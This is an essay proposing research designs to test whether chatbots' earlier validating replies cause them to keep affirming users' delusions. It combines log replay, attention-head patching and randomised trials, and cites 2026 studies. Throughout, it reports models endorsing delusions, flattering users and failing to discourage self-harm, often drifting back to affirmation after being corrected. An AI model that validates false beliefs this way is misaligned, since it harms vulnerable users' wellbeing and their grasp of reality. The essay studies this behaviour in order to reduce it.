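The four-pathway model of the 19 users' logs suggests that a chatbot keeps validating a user because of its own earlier replies, and this hypothesis is a good candidate for a study that joins all three kinds of evidence.

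A small experiment from November 2026 points the same way. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) had simulated users bring delusional claims to several models and tried to stop the models from affirming them. Luthra told a model to be honest, told it that its replies had made the user more confident, and had it assess itself partway through. Each attempt produced explicit pushback, but the models went back to affirming the claims within a few turns. They criticised the same claims correctly outside the conversation, so they didn't lack the knowledge. Luthra's best explanation is that the earlier validating replies influenced the later ones, but Luthra did not test this, and most of the interventions used one small model.

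The models drifted back when the simulated user returned to the original theme, so the user's persistence could also explain the result. The length of the conversation could too, if models follow their safety training less reliably as the input grows. A combined study has to separate these explanations.

### Finding the pattern in logs

Researchers would start by looking for pairs of similar user messages, sent at similar points in two conversations, where the chatbot had validated the user often earlier in one conversation and rarely in the other. The hypothesis predicts more validation in the chatbot's replies to the first group of messages. If the replies validated users equally often in both groups, researchers would have little reason to continue.

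A difference would not confirm the hypothesis, because a chatbot that has validated often may have been talking to a more insistent user. This step is easy for anyone who already has the logs, but few people have them.

### Replaying conversations with edited replies

Replay removes much of this ambiguity, because researchers can change the chatbot's earlier replies and keep the user's messages the same. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) developed most of the method for this in *DelusionEval*. They took 589 histories of up to about 20 messages from the logs of 18 people who had reported harm. They gave a current model each history up to one of the user's messages, scored its reply for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion, then repeated this for the user's next message. They never added the model's new reply to the history, so every model responded to the same conversation.

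The table shows how often some of the models endorsed a delusion or discouraged self-harm. The two columns come from different sets of histories, which the team chose because the original chatbot had shown the behaviour in question.

| Source of the reply | Endorsed a delusion | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 85.4% | 28.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 30.0% |
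| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 70.0% |

These results count against a strong version of the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 read histories in which the chatbot had endorsed delusions in most of its replies, and almost never did so itself. Another model had written those replies, so GPT-5.4 may not have continued them as it would its own. But GPT-4o had written most of them, and it endorsed delusions less than half as often on replay as in the original conversations. Some of that drop occurred because the team picked passages where the chatbot had behaved badly, so a fresh attempt would usually look better. The researchers also suspect that the original product had instructions or memories that the replay lacked.

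With 350 earlier messages added, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1 per cent of replies, up from 30.0 per cent. Part of this rise may be due to which conversations remained in the comparison, because only six people supplied the self-harm histories and only long conversations have 350 earlier messages.

To separate length from the content of earlier replies, the researchers fitted this equation:

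chance of a behaviour = α + β₁ × (added messages / 100) + β₂ × (share of earlier replies with that behaviour / 0.1)

Here β₁ is the effect of 100 more messages when the share of earlier replies with the behaviour stays the same. It was about 4 percentage points for delusional replies, 6 for replies that expressed a bond with the user, and indistinguishable from zero for sycophantic replies. Earlier replies therefore probably explain only part of the behaviour for delusional replies. However, an automatic grader measured the share of earlier replies imperfectly, so β₁ could include some of the effect of earlier replies if that share is correlated with the number of messages.

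The team did not edit the earlier replies, which is the decisive test. Researchers could replay each history in four versions, with the same final message from the user:

- with the chatbot's validating replies as they were;
- with neutral replies of the same length on the same subject;
- with the validating replies presented as another chatbot's, in a transcript that the user has pasted in;
- with no history at all.

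Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model validates the final message 70 per cent of the time in the first version, 40 per cent in the second and 30 per cent with no history. Validation in the earlier replies would then account for 30 of the 40 percentage points between the first version and no history, and the rest of the conversation for 10. If neutral replies left the rate at 70 per cent, the hypothesis would be wrong. If the pasted transcript had the same effect as the model's own replies, the effect would come from the text, regardless of who wrote it.

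Editing a chatbot's replies can leave the user's next messages out of place, because the user was responding to the original wording. For example, "Yes, exactly!" makes no sense after a neutral reply. Researchers would have to keep only the passages that read naturally in every version, which would leave them with fewer and perhaps milder conversations.

They would also have to decide which replies count as validating. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) offers some guidance from 4,200 simulated conversations with six models. The researchers paired each conversation in which a distressed user held a delusion with one in which the user was only distressed. In the delusional conversations, longer runs of replies that accepted the user's premises went with fewer suggestions to seek help (a correlation of −0.44). In the others, they went with slightly more (+0.26). Runs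 of emotional comfort went with fewer suggestions in both kinds of conversation. The researchers call the effect of accepted premises "narrative debt", but present it as a hypothesis, because a model that accepts premises easily may also be one that seldom suggests help. The replies to edit first are therefore those that accept a false premise, and the comforting ones can stay.

A conversation history can also push a model the other way. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, tested five models on an invented user called Lee. According to Futurism's *Certain Chatbots Vastly Worse For AI Psychosis, Study Finds*, Lee begins with harmless curiosity and comes to believe that the world is a simulation. The models received none, some or all of this conversation before answering a set of worrying messages. According to The Insider's Russian-language news report, *Чат-боты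 Grok, ChatGPT-4o и Gemini склонны усиливать бредовые идеи в разговоре*, the full history of 116 messages made GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro more dangerous, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant did more to bring Lee back to reality.

A long chat history may give the chatbot both a pattern of validating replies to continue and evidence that the user is unwell. Editing only the chatbot's earlier replies would separate these two effects, because the evidence in the user's messages would stay.

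The computing costs little. Moore, Mock and colleagues spent about $3,500 on 45 full runs, including the grading. Preparing the data is more demanding, since eight people checked the conversations by hand for identifying details. They could not do this reliably for the longer histories, so the team has not released those histories, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis of length.

### Locating and altering the components

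If editing the replies changed what the model wrote next, researchers could look for the components responsible, using an open-weight model that confirms delusions often enough to study. In simulations by Aquilina and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B and two other small open-weight models confirmed delusional content in 53 to 61 per cent of replies to deluded users, and Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 did so in less than 5 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B is a natural choice because researchers have already mapped its opinion heads, but a mechanism found there may not matter in commercial models that have mostly stopped confirming delusions.

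Validation takes many tokens, so one answer letter is not enough to measure it. Researchers could write a validating and a challenging reply to the same message, then calculate which the model finds more probable:

preference = log P(validating reply) − log P(challenging reply)

Researchers could then patch attention heads from a run with a neutral history into a run with a validating history to find which heads carry the history's effect on this preference.

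If the hypothesis is right, these heads read from the model's own earlier replies. If they are instead heads that read the user's messages, such as the opinion heads, the model is following the user and the hypothesis is wrong. Hundreds of components may also each contribute a little. The hypothesis could then still be true, but researchers would have no small set of components to alter.

If a few attention heads did carry the effect, researchers could stop them from attending to the model's earlier replies and let the model write whole conversations. Validation should then fall by more than it does when researchers block the same number of randomly chosen heads. If it doesn't, either the proposed mechanism is wrong or the model can produce the same behaviour in another way. Researchers would also have to check that the altered model still agrees when agreement is justified and stays coherent,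 as they would with any steering vector. For this alteration, they would also need to check that the model still remembers plans it proposed and questions it asked, because it needs its earlier replies to do so.

A simpler method, which needs no access to internals, might work as well. A program could delete validating sentences from the history before the model reads it, while the user still sees them on screen. Summarising the history instead might make the replies worse. When Aquilina and colleagues had open-weight models summarise the conversation before each reply, the models suggested help less often and, if anything, confirmed delusions more. If deletion reduced validation as much as blocking the heads did, the trial could use deletion, and the work on internals would explain why it works.

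### Randomising people

In the trial, each participant would name a belief they hold but are not certain of, such as that tap water is killing their houseplants. They would rate their certainty from 0 to 100, discuss the belief with either the altered or the unaltered model, and rate their certainty again immediately afterwards and four weeks later. Neither the participants nor the people analysing the ratings would know which model each participant had used.

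The earlier steps examine why the model keeps validating users, while the trial tests whether that validation affects their beliefs. If the altered model validated less but people's beliefs ended up the same, the explanation of the model's behaviour could still be right, with validation doing little to change beliefs. If the altered model did not validate less in live conversations, perhaps because people pressed it harder than the logged users had, the trial could not show whether validation affects beliefs.

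The likely effect is small. In this illustration, with invented figures, the alteration cuts the share of validating replies from 60 to 30 per cent, and a validating reply makes a person 4 points more certain than another reply would. The expected difference between the groups is then 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it by the usual 5 per cent standard,

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference²

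If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the study would need 2 × 7.84 × 400 / 1.44, or about 4,400 people in each group.

Adjusting for the first rating can reduce the required sample, because much of the spread in final ratings comes from differences that existed before the chat. If the two ratings have a correlation of 0.8, the adjusted study needs only 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 times the original sample, or about 1,600 per group. In the next table, the correlation stays at 0.8 and one other assumption changes at a time.

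| Assumption | Expected difference | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.2 points | 1,600 |
| The alteration cuts validation only to 45 per cent | 0.6 points | 6,300 |
| A validating reply adds 8 points of certainty | 2.4 points | 390 |
| Everyone reads one prepared reply, validating or not | 4 points | 140 |

Given the last row, researchers should first show people prepared replies. An experiment with about 300 participants could establish whether validation has a 4-point effect before anyone pays for a trial more than ten times as large.

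Data from real conversations suggest that a correlation of 0.8 is optimistic. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people rate a belief from 0 to 100 before and after asking GPT-4o for everyday advice. The change in rating had a standard deviation of about 22 points. If each rating had an SD of 20 and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.8, it would be only about 13. If changes in the trial varied as much as they did in this study, the trial would need about 3,700 people per group when ratings have an SD of 20, and about 4,600 when they have an SD of 30. Some of the chatbots were told to steer people, which probably made the changes more varied. A pilot of a few hundred people would give a better estimate.

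The rating after four weeks is the hardest to interpret. If half of a 1.2-point difference had faded, a trial with 1,600 people per group would have only about a 29 per cent chance of detecting the rest. Dropouts would lower that chance further. Researchers should decide in advance whether the trial is about immediate or lasting change, because studying lasting change could require four times as many participants.

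Validation could have an effect even if the result is not statistically significant. With 1,600 people per group and a correlation of 0.8, the margin of error is about 0.8 points either way. An estimate of 0.1 would therefore rule out the predicted effect of 1.2 points, but an estimate of 0.7 would be consistent with both that effect and no effect.

If the chat and all three ratings cost a hypothetical $15 per participant, two groups of 1,600 would cost $48,000, and each extra group would add $24,000. One extra group could talk to a model with random heads blocked, and another could discuss an unrelated subject. If the budget covers only one of these, the unrelated chat is probably more useful, because without it researchers can't tell whether either model raised certainty.

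### What ethics rules out

The most direct experiment would randomly assign some people to a chatbot that reinforces their delusions. The people most likely to show an effect are those it could harm most, so no ethics board should approve it. Researchers could instead run two other kinds of trial.

Researchers can reduce validation below its usual level, as in the design above, so that nobody receives more of the suspected harm than the ordinary model would give them. But they can't learn from such a trial what extra validation does. They can't extrapolate to higher levels either, because some effects in the steered-model trial peaked at a moderate steering strength.

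The "usual level" also depends on the model. Someone who normally uses a commercial chatbot that rarely confirms delusions could get far more validation from an unaltered Llama, so even the control group could face a new risk. The researchers could screen out people with a history of psychosis or mania, restrict the topics, and have clinicians watch for warning signs, but they would then learn less about the people who most need protection.

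The alternative is to increase validation only for low-stakes beliefs. Shen and colleagues worked within similar limits. Some of their chatbots had an aim that was hidden from participants during the chat, such as selling something. A review board approved the deception, and the researchers avoided extreme subjects such as self-harm and explained everything to participants at the end. But one of the beliefs was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments, and a participant who acted on it could lose money. Beliefs about houseplants are safer, but people may give them up more easily than a belief that gives their life meaning.

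Deception also makes lasting change harder to measure. Researchers who reveal the truth right after the chat may undo the effect they want to measure four weeks later. If they wait, participants spend a month with a belief that the researchers strengthened on purpose. Shen and colleagues explained the deception in the same session and took no later measurements. Researchers have less to reveal in a trial that only reduces validation, so that design suits a long follow-up better.

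Aquilina and colleagues point out that their scores describe what models write, and that testing whether such replies worsen psychosis would require following patients under clinical supervision. A study could offer a less validating chatbot to patients who already use chatbots heavily, and follow them alongside their usual care. Patients would be hard to recruit, and each would need far more staff time than an online volunteer.

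### Cheaper combinations

Researchers can combine logs and model internals without recruiting participants if they end the study at the altered model. They could find out whether earlier replies cause later validation, and developers could use the answer to make models recover better from a bad reply. The study would not show whether that validation affects anyone's beliefs.

Researchers could also combine logs with surveys, though they would lose random assignment. A company or research group could ask consenting users to rate a belief before and after an ordinary conversation, then link the ratings to the text. This would capture beliefs people care about, in conversations they chose to have. But whatever prompted the conversation could also make users more certain. A user who has just argued with her sister may become surer that her sister envies her, regardless of what the chatbot writes.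 Being asked to rate a belief may also make people warier of the reply. If a company was already releasing a less validating model to a random half of its users, surveying both halves could turn the release into an experiment with little extra work, though outside researchers would still need the company's cooperation.

Simulated users are the cheapest option, and researchers can give them delusions without harming anyone, but the results depend on easily overlooked details. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) used 56 conversations of 20 turns, with the language model Kimi K2 playing the user. It tested two versions of ChatGPT, each through the ordinary chat website and through the API, which lets programs call a model directly. Most automated tests use the API.

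Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed almost twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, and referred users to outside help about one-fortieth as often. GPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction, so researchers can't apply a standard correction. When the team retested the same API model two months later, its behaviour had reversed. Human graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviours), and each combination of model and interface had only 14 conversations. Still, these results are good reasons to run a fixed copy of an open-weight model in any combined study, and to be cautious about applying the study's findings to a commercial product.

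Simulated users also react to each reply, so conversations with two versions of a chatbot soon diverge. Aquilina and colleagues name this as a limit on their comparison of prompts and recommend replaying frozen histories instead. But the user in a frozen history can't respond to a better reply. Researchers could use replay to find the cause of a single reply, then use simulated users to check whether an improvement lasts over a whole conversation.

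None of these simulations measures human belief. A language model might be able to estimate how far a person's belief moved by reading the conversation. Shen and colleagues tested this by giving four models the transcript and the person's first rating, then having them predict the second. Predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46. Adding the person's demographic details and personality scores made little consistent difference.

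These correlations are well above chance, but the predictions were not accurate. The typical (root-mean-square) error was 20 to 22 points. Predicting no change for everyone would have given an error of about 22, so even the best model, GPT-4o, reduced the error by only about a tenth. Existing tools for detecting manipulation did worse. Most of their scores were almost unrelated to how far beliefs moved, and the best had a correlation of 0.14.

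In this trial, the models' bias would matter as much as their random errors. Without the personal details, GPT-4o's predictions were 1.3 points too low on average and Llama-3.1-70B's were 2.8 points too high. The expected difference between the groups is 1.2 points. A constant bias would cancel out when researchers compared the groups, but Llama's errors varied with the chatbot's hidden aim. A model that tends to predict persuasion when the chatbot validates people could produce the expected difference even if no real person had changed their mind.

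Predictions could still help researchers choose what to test. They could generate hundreds of pairs of replies from the altered and unaltered models, have a language model pick the pairs whose two replies are most likely to affect belief differently, and show people only those pairs. They would base the result on participants' ratings, and could use each new experiment to check whether the language model's predictions were improving. Because the chosen replies would not be typical, the experiment would overstate the average effect of the alteration.
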